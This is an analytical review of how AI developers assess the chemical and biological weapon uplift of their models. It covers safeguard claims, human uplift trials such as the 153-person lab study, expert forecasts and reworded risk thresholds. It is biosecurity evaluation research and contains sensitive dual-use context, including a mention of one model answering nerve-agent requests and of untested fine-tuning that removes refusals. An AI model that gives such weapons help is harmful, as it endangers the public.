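A "cannot rule out" verdict is convenient for a company because it doesn't have to prove that its model is safe or admit that it has built something dangerous. Some of the companies' decisions are consistent with this motive. OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent but not o3, which had similar scores, and by July it had spent more than a year preparing its biological safeguards. Anthropic took a precautionary approach to the threshold for which it had protections ready, but ruled out that its model had reached the one for which it had barely defined them.

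But a company that cared only about convenience could more easily have declared the model safe. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to underreport biological capabilities or test too little, because safeguards cause friction. Perrigo reports that Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time, and Kaplan stressed that Anthropic did not want its safeguards to affect customers. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 went against that commercial interest. Google's follow-up also fits this explanation poorly, since Google later answered the open question about Deep Think and kept safeguards on its next model even after clearing that model.

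It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is honestly weighing costs or serving its own interests, because the two lead to nearly the same behaviour. In both cases, the company acts on slight evidence when protection is cheap and demands more when it is expensive. Outsiders would need the company's probability estimates to tell the two apart. If they learned that Anthropic had privately put the danger at 30 per cent for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, for instance, they could ask whether it had really weighed the costs.

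On present evidence, saturation best explains when the doubt began, and uncertainty about physical work best explains why it has lasted at the lower thresholds. The critics' explanation is strongest at the higher thresholds, where Anthropic has conceded the point. Convenience may have decided some close cases, but it doesn't explain why the evidence was inconclusive.

### When safety depends on the safeguards

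These designations are part of a shift that Stein-Perlman noticed in 2025, when companies began to rely on safeguards to argue that their models were safe. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that a developer can argue either that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that the model is safe even if it has them. Companies still made the first argument for Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, but not for the more powerful models released with or after them.

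When a company protects its model as though it were dangerous, readers could examine the protections instead of disputing what 63 per cent on a planning trial means, but the protections turned out to be hard to examine too. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence, though not a complete argument, that their safeguards against misuse were fairly robust. Google had revealed almost nothing about how well its safeguards worked, and xAI's claims seemed dubious, partly because its model still answered direct requests about a nerve agent.

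Claims about protection against theft were even weaker. Anthropic's standard did not cover theft by many insiders with access to the systems that run its models, an exception Anthropic added shortly before the standard took effect. OpenAI did not say whether it had met its own standard for High models, and Stein-Perlman called that standard so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Published safeguards can also fail unnoticed, as when Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

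Even with good information about safeguards, we would need to know what the scores mean, because how much protection a model needs depends on how dangerous it is without any. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker working without AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and that safeguards completely block 95 per cent of attackers.

| | Chance with full use of the model | Average chance with safeguards in place |
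|---|---|---|
| Model that doubles the chance | 0.2% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 0.2% = 0.105% |
| Model that multiplies it by fifty | 5% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345% |

With the same safeguards, the average danger is almost the same as it was without AI in the first row, but more than three times as high in the second. Both models could receive the same "cannot rule out" verdict, so a company can't tell from the verdict alone which row it is in or whether its safeguards are good enough.

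The meaning of the score also matters outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It reported in February 2026 that this had mostly not happened, because its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can act on a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if it can afford the remedy, but it will have more trouble persuading a legislature to impose that remedy on everyone.

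The meaning of a "cannot rule out" verdict matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor users, keep classifiers running or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. A company that can't interpret such a score can add protections to a closed model and keep investigating, but it has to decide what the score means before it releases an open-weight model.

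## Do test scores track what people can do in practice?

Only studies with human participants can show whether a model that scores higher also makes its users more capable. In studies from 2025 and 2026, people with AI often did much better at written or computer-based tasks than people with only the internet. But in the one large laboratory trial so far, the people with AI did not finish the work more often.

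### Protocols, test questions and plans

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether AI helps non-experts write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, which means recreating a live virus from genetic material. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used leading models as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

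Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 10 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34 per cent with AI, which is 3.4 times as high. If 50 per cent succeed without AI, the rate with AI is about 82 per cent, which is 1.6 times as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the result as "almost five times more likely", which is about right only if hardly anyone succeeded without AI.

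AISI marks AI-written protocols out of ten, and a mark below five means something essential is missing. It checked the marks by having a selection of protocols tried in a laboratory. This is good evidence that a high mark reflects a feasible protocol, but it does not show that a non-expert who writes a feasible protocol could follow it. Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", but without a comparison group this does not show uplift.

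*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is a broader study by researchers from Scale AI (which supplies data and tests to AI developers), SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. They used eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer computer tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could use AI. Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

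These novices also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. On a very hard test, a fourfold gain can still leave people wrong most of the time. Virologists average about 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, so someone who improved fourfold, from 5 to 20 per cent, would still score below them.

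Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of AI than most beginners would. Most of those who answered written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. The researchers saw this as a reason to trust them not to cheat, but it also gave frustrated participants without AI little reason to persist.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran the largest of these studies and the only one to cover all four classes of CBRN weapon. None of their 527 volunteers had finished a degree in a relevant subject. Each wrote an attack plan as a specified attacker, who in three of the four classes was one person with $7,500. One group had only a search engine. Another had an unnamed pre-release model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it using the model. Specialists graded each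 plan without knowing whether the model had been used.

An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard, and biological plans showed the least uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, there was no longer material uplift in a follow-up test.

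The results show that the quality of a model's answers can be a poor predictor of how much the model helps people. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69 per cent of chemical cases and 68 per cent of radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans improved enough to count. Reporting a single "CBRN" result would have hidden this difference.

The strict standard also allows a finding of "no material uplift" when the model gave some help. For instance, the operational parts of chemical plans improved somewhat when people revised them with the model. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the specialists could only estimate whether they would have worked.

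### The 153-person laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks. Most earlier laboratory trials had ten or fewer participants or were short.

Google cited the same trial in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, under the name Panoplia Laboratories. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial, explains that this is Active Site's former name. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio paid for much of the work, so this is also the trial whose funding the Forum had announced. All of these references are to one trial, so they count as one piece of evidence.

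Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Together, the five tasks modelled reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

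The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The table gives this result from Hong and colleagues and the rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
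| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

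None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, although the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The group with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The trial was too small to measure a modest effect on work this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8 per cent.

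The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered result. But people with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. AI seems likely to have given people a modest benefit rather than a very large one.

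### Why gains on paper did not carry over

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the written studies and the laboratory trial. If AI had multiplied the success rate in the laboratory by 4.16, as it did accuracy in the Scale AI study, about 27 per cent of the AI group would have finished the core tasks, or 21 people instead of four.

Part of the explanation is that people in the laboratory had to complete every stage. AI seems to have helped people grow cells, but more than four in five then failed to assemble the DNA or produce the virus, with or without AI.

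The results for the separate tasks only partly fit another argument sceptics would make, that text cannot teach hand skills. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet novices did much better at it than the researchers had expected, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI did not appear to raise success at assembling DNA, even though that task involves a lot of planning on a computer, which should suit a language model.

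Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces of DNA, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

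So the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, 31 of the 60 people had made a planning mistake that would have caused even an expert to fail at the hands-on part, and the models had often given them wrong advice.

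A suitable test could have predicted this failure. AISI had found that models could look up the DNA sequences they needed but struggled to join them in the right order, even though their general biology scores were high at the time. People who relied on AI for this task did badly. A score may therefore track practice quite well when the test closely matches a step that people find difficult.

Novices also have trouble getting the most out of a model. In the Scale AI study, models alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without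 it became more convinced it would have helped.

More practice might improve these results, but the evidence for that is weak. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

### What a null result from 2025 says about newer models

Participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes that appear in the transcripts. Newer models also handled badly written prompts better, which matters for beginners.

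Better advice might have doubled the share of the group who assembled the DNA, from 16 to 32 per cent. If all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled it instead of 12. This rough estimate assumes that everyone was as capable in the laboratory as the 29 who planned correctly. Those who assembled the DNA would still have had to produce the virus, which only 18 per cent managed.

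Newer models still have some trouble with planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan this kind of DNA work from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, passed 27 per cent of the tasks that required a full protocol. It rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge, but it could not reliably combine separate operations into a working plan. With ten attempts at each task, Astra solved 36 of the 50 at least once, but a user would have to recognise the correct plan to benefit. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have already outperformed the median expert on narrower jobs such as designing DNA fragments.

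Active Site plans to repeat its trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. The 2025 result is weak evidence about current models. It makes a large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't limit how large the effect of later models could be.

The rate in the internet-only group is still useful because researchers can compare new results against it. METR points out that experts had disagreed widely about how well novices would do without AI. In the trial, the rate was about 7 per cent for these tasks under these conditions.

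### Using trials to calibrate cheaper tests

Four new leading models appeared during the trial, so METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers rely on in between. This would not work for open-weight models, because their developers cannot strengthen the safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger.

Cost may be less of an obstacle to running trials than it seems. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at about $2.9 million. METR thinks it is harder to find people who can run such a trial well than to fund it. It also says that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place.

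The transcript analysis is an early step towards the "correlates of uplift" that SecureBio hopes to find. Researchers identified mistakes in models' advice that held people back, then checked whether newer models made them, which costs far less than another trial. But fixing a mistake does not prove that more people would succeed. To show that a test predicts uplift, researchers need several models with different scores and a separate measurement of how much each one helps people.

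The 2025 trial cannot show how the effects of different models compare, because participants could switch freely between models and the researchers measured a single effect for all of them. A new trial could randomly assign some people to an older model and others to a newer one. If it measured completion of all the core tasks, it would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Counting intermediate steps would require fewer people, but would give weaker evidence about whether anyone could finish all the core tasks.

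### From a test score to epidemic risk

Even with a reliable measure of laboratory uplift, we would not know how much the risk of an epidemic had changed. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to address this by asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

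The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. If AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

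These figures are a useful record of what experts believed, but only the experts' judgement connects the test score to the epidemic. The increase also cannot be attributed to troubleshooting alone, because AI that matches the best virologists on this test would probably also be better at many other things, and the experts may have taken that into account.

A TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh reports that most of the forecasters did not expect AI to surpass humans on the test until after 2030, although a model had already done so. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk had already risen to 1.5 per cent, but someone who learns that AI reached a milestone years early may reasonably conclude that it means less than they had thought.

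The Active Site trial offered a way to check such judgements. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The group consisted of 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records (median) | 8% | 16% |
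| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the furthest from the result, though with only 17 virologists, the difference from the other groups could be due to chance. The people who knew the laboratory work best were not the best at predicting how beginners would manage it, which is a reason for caution about using expert opinion to estimate risk from test scores.

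The trial changed the survey respondents' views of the danger only slightly. When 65 of them answered again three months later, after seeing the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

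Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical trial in which 25 per cent of people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. The median risk estimate rose to 0.7 per cent. In the 2025 study, a high score on a written test raised the median expert's estimate to 1.5 per cent, about twice as high. The two studies used different panels, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, it is odd that a test score raised estimates more than direct evidence of a fivefold gain in the laboratory. The experts in 2025 may have assumed that a high score would come with even larger practical gains.

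*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by GovAI, starts from what people can do rather than from a model's test score. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also produced significant results in a study of operational risk.

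The laboratory trial provides no evidence that mid-2025 models met the first of these conditions. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between its two groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The tasks were also easier than making influenza. The rest of the estimate relies on historical cases and expert judgement, including about how many people would try.

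### Which attackers the studies cover

| Attacker | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Beginner working only at a computer | large gains in protocol writing (AISI) and accuracy (the Scale AI study) |
| Lone planner with little training or money | material uplift in radiological plans only (Gupta and colleagues) |
| Beginner with a laboratory and materials | no significant effect from mid-2025 models (Hong and colleagues) |
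| Beginner who has to find a laboratory and materials | planning only |
| Trained biologist doing laboratory work | none |
| Expert team designing a new weapon | none |
| State programme | none |
| Chemical, radiological or nuclear attacker doing physical work | none |

The Active Site participants resemble the people with basic training described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds. But their 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while Anthropic assumes an attacker has up to a year. On the other hand, the participants had an equipped laboratory and did not need to hide what they were doing.

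Many biosecurity experts worry more about trained people than about beginners, but no study here measures how much AI helps trained people in a laboratory. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now because they will be harder to run than trials with beginners. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped people grow cells. This is only weak evidence about trained people, because even the most experienced participants had spent no more than two weeks practising the main techniques.

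## What happened when thresholds were made more specific

Developers have already made some of the changes that critics of broad risk labels recommend. Anthropic and Meta now distinguish between kinds of chemical and biological danger, Google has added a lower level of concern, and outside researchers have proposed going much further. If the critics are right, a narrower threshold should make it easier to tell from the published evidence whether a model has crossed it. Readers now know more about what each company fears, but the companies' conclusions about their models still depend heavily on judgements that readers cannot check.

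### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic's policy at first had one CBRN threshold, for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. In March 2025 Anthropic added another, for models that help state programmes with moderate resources. Both thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and set one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2).

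CB-1, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), is close to the old threshold for beginners. Both give an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. The 2025 policy also described an attacker with funding and up to a year, and compared the model's help with the online resources of 2023. CB-1 doesn't mention money, time or a baseline for comparison.

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in more specific terms on 26 May 2026. Two days later, it printed the old and new wordings side by side in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

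| | Before 26 May 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to novel weapons |
| Task | create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | design and deploy a new agent from start to finish, which would otherwise take one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
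| Harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | not stated | for example, the best AI models of 2023 |

This is a clear improvement by the critics' standards, because a reader now knows roughly how much money and training the attackers have, how rare the missing skill is, and what to compare the model with.

Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's changelog. In the system card, Anthropic says the revision clarifies what it had always meant, and that it believes its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, calling the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and the change a weakening of the policy. He also objects that the new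 wording treats a lack of scarce expertise as the only bottleneck that counts.

The most important change is from significantly helping an expert team to replacing a specialist, and Mowshowitz is right that this makes the threshold harder to cross. A model that halves the time a team needs has helped it significantly without replacing anyone. But "strictly harder" is an overstatement, because the required harm has fallen from far more than COVID-19 caused to about the same amount. A model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold and might not have crossed the old one.

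The two thresholds also leave a gap. A trained virologist who wants to make a known weapon is too skilled to fall under CB-1 and falls outside CB-2, which requires an attempt at something new. Many biosecurity experts worry most about people like this. The gap has probably made little difference so far, since Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the resulting protections to all users who don't have a special exemption. The gap would matter if the company had to decide whether skilled attackers call for stronger protections than beginners do.

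### Whether any verdict turned on the new wording

Opus 4.8 was the first model Anthropic judged against the new threshold, mostly by comparing it with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already placed Mythos Preview below the old threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. The company concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, so it ran only automated tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with volunteers.

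*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that a model's falling short of a raised threshold doesn't show whether it reached the old one. This is correct, but Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview partly answers the objection. If Mythos Preview was below the old threshold, a model weaker in every relevant way was below it too. Of the 21 chemical and biological scores the system card lists for both models, Opus 4.8's was lower on 16, the same on three and higher on two. As the post points out, the two exceptions are a reason for some doubt, but they are hardly enough to suggest that Opus 4.8 would have crossed the old threshold.

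Claude Mythos 5 is a much more likely case. In its system card, Anthropic judges that the model does not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to the old threshold, which covered models that "significantly help threat actors", although the sentence about Mythos 5 does not specify the scale of the harm.

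So the verdict on Mythos 5 may well have depended on the rewording. We can't be sure, because Anthropic might have found that the model's help did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19. The company could settle the matter by publishing its verdict under both wordings, as Google could for the 2025 rewording of its own CBRN threshold. The timing is awkward, since the new wording took effect about two weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use. But nothing published shows that the company changed the threshold in order to pass the model.

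The verdict affected safeguards less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built the policy on "if-then" commitments, which require stricter protection for a model that exceeds a certain capability. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. It did something similar for Fable 5 without finding that the model had crossed CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked", partly out of concern that the model could speed up state weapons programmes. The old wording described that danger, but Anthropic acted on it at its own discretion.

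### Who can tell whether a model replaces a specialist

The new CB-2 threshold is easier to understand than the old one, but no easier to test. Only a few hundred people may have the relevant expertise, and they are also the people best able to judge whether a model has it. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, and a narrower threshold makes suitable judges harder to find.

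Anthropic now sorts its automated tests by threshold, which helps readers. The virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test and the test on DNA orders relate to known weapons, while two tests of biological design and prediction relate to novel ones. A high virology score therefore no longer seems to count equally as evidence of every kind of danger.

In one of the tests for novel weapons, the model must predict how unfamiliar RNA sequences behave from a small set of measurements, then design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic considers a model's result notable if its average beats three-quarters of them, and more notable if it beats the best of them. Opus 4.8 did better than 90 per cent of the participants at prediction but fell short of the three-quarters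 threshold for design.

These figures are clear, but they can't establish whether the model could replace a specialist. The participants were strong candidates in the job market, not the few hundred leading specialists CB-2 refers to. The task also covers only one early part of the work, and Anthropic describes success at the task as necessary but insufficient. *Review of the CB risk determination* found no newer automated test for CB-2, although Anthropic has released several stronger models since this one.

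Anthropic has not fixed in advance which results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It writes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail about the evaluations it will use to decide this. It also judges some models by comparison with others. For example, it placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 because it found that the model did not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Mythos 5, which it had also placed below CB-2. The verdict on Mythos 5 was unclear, and if it was wrong, the verdict on Opus 5 may be wrong too, even if the comparison was accurate.

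Readers of the reworded threshold therefore have to judge whether a handful of experts can recognise a substitute for one of the world's best specialists, rather than what "significantly help" means and which teams count.

### Meta's two outcomes and one set of tests

Meta pairs each kind of attacker with a kind of weapon. Its first outcome, CB1, is the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and its second, CB2, is the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. This pairing separates the problem of a beginner with a crude weapon from that of an expert with a pandemic agent. Anthropic uses similar names for different thresholds.

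Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how the company applies these definitions. Code World Model is a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about software, and Meta has released its weights for anyone to download. Meta sorted its biological tests by the skill they measure and by how close they come to real harm:

| | Public tests | Private tests of dual-use skills | Private tests close to real harm |
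|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, written and tacit | LAB-Bench literature questions; Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy questions | Virology Capabilities Test; a molecular biology test | Meta's own knowledge test; a human pathogen test |
| Designing and fixing experiments | BioLP-Bench; LAB-Bench protocol and sequence questions | none | Meta's own protocol test |

Meta uses the whole set of tests for both outcomes. Meta doesn't say which tests concern low-skilled attackers and which concern experts, or what score would suggest that a model had enabled either outcome. The set focuses on biology, although CB1 includes chemical weapons.

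Meta would have reached the same verdict with a single "CBRN" label, because it based the verdict on a comparison with other models. It found that Code World Model consistently performed at or below the level of three models that people could already download, Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of either outcome. If the tests cover the relevant skills, this reasoning holds for any attacker, because nobody gains much from a model that is no better than one they can already get.

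The comparison shows only that the model adds little to what is already available. Zhang reports that OpenAI's own pre-release study of gpt-oss concluded that releasing it could add new biological capabilities. A model as capable as gpt-oss-120b may add nothing further, but that level of capability is not necessarily safe.

Meta's definitions do help readers find a weakness in the testing that a vaguer threshold would have hidden. The company assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what happens when someone retrains the model to remove its refusals or improve its dangerous skills. That assumption fits the low-skilled attacker in CB1 fairly well, but it is a poor fit for the well-resourced group of highly skilled people that Meta's policy describes in CB2, who could hire someone to do the retraining. Meta recognises the value of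 testing retrained models and intends to explore it in future.

### What cyberattacks cost

Google's work on cyberattacks is the best example of a score that outsiders could relate to a danger. As part of its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, the company divided past attacks into phases and asked specialists what each phase had cost the attackers. If a model can carry out a phase, its success rate can be turned into money:

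expected saving = success rate × what the phase used to cost − cost of using the model

Suppose a phase of an attack used to take $300,000 of skilled work, using the model costs $30,000, and the attacker still has to pay for the skilled work if the model fails. (These numbers are invented.) A model that succeeds half the time then saves $120,000 on average, and one that succeeds nine times in ten saves $240,000. A reader who doubts the cost estimate, or doubts that success on a test task carries over to a real network, can see how much a different figure would change the result.

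The clarity comes from the cost data, not from the wording of the threshold. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework defines its cyber level as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". That is vaguer than its CBRN level, which at least specifies attackers with low to medium resources. Critics who focus on wording may therefore be asking for too little.

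The cost model also leaves questions open, though they are narrower than the question of what "uplift" means. Google asked only one or two specialists about each past attack. Converting a saving into harm requires knowing how many more people would attack if it were cheaper. An attacker who fails may also be caught instead of paying someone else.

No one can currently build the same model for biology, because biological attacks have been rare and none provides data on the costs of deliberately starting a pandemic. Much of what governments know about state programmes is also secret.

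The costs of each phase of an attack add up, so saving money on one phase makes the whole attack cheaper, whatever happens in the others. Comparing costs works when attackers can buy the skills they lack. But in biology the main question is often whether the attacker can complete a step at all, and a table of prices would not show a step at which the attacker is certain to fail.

The nearest biological equivalent is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It converts capabilities into expected deaths using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario, AI help adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. The damage is greater if AI also helps people discover new viruses, and mitigations can lower the risk significantly. Readers can see which parts of such an estimate rest on judgement, but they can't check it against a record of past attacks.

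Google's main change for CBRN in April 2026 was to add a "tracked" level below the existing critical one. Both levels involve the same attackers and the same unnamed "reference scenarios", but the harm at the tracked level is "significant but not severe". A model that reaches the tracked level needs protections and an assessment of the remaining risk. Google requires a full safety case only at the critical level. The company can therefore respond to the risk of smaller attacks without declaring a catastrophe possible. The new level makes the size of the feared harm a little clearer, but it doesn't specify the path to that harm, and a single judgment still covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

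### Building questions from the attack

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, which Gary Ackerman and colleagues published in 2025, starts from the attack rather than from available biology questions. Its designers divided a biological attack into broad categories, those into elements, and those into tasks, then wrote questions for the tasks. They covered operations as well as laboratory science and allowed for attackers of differing ability. The first version covers only bacteria. The team kept 1,010 of more than 7,000 candidate questions after removing duplicates and those that would reveal little about uplift.

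This structure addresses the problem of averages and would be an improvement over a single biology score. An evaluator can report that a model has improved at one part of an attack and not at others, and anyone with access to the structure can see which parts have no questions.

However, detailed results require many questions. If the 1,010 questions were spread evenly over a hundred tasks, each task would have about ten, and a score of 50 per cent on one task would have a margin of error of around 30 points either way. Evaluators would have to combine tasks to get a reliable figure, which would lose some of the detail. They would also still be testing a model's answers, not whether a beginner could act on them. Someone would therefore still have to judge how much each step holds attackers back, but would know which step each score belongs to.

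### Fixing the attacker before the test

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The description would work like the plan that medical researchers register before a trial so that they can't choose the most convenient analysis after seeing the results.

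Applied to the current thresholds, the list shows what they still leave out.

| Attribute | Anthropic, known weapons | Anthropic, novel weapons | Meta, CB2 | Google, CBRN level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill and knowledge of the field | basic, such as an undergraduate science degree | recent PhDs from top programmes | high | not stated |
| Organisation | individuals or groups | a team | a group | not stated |
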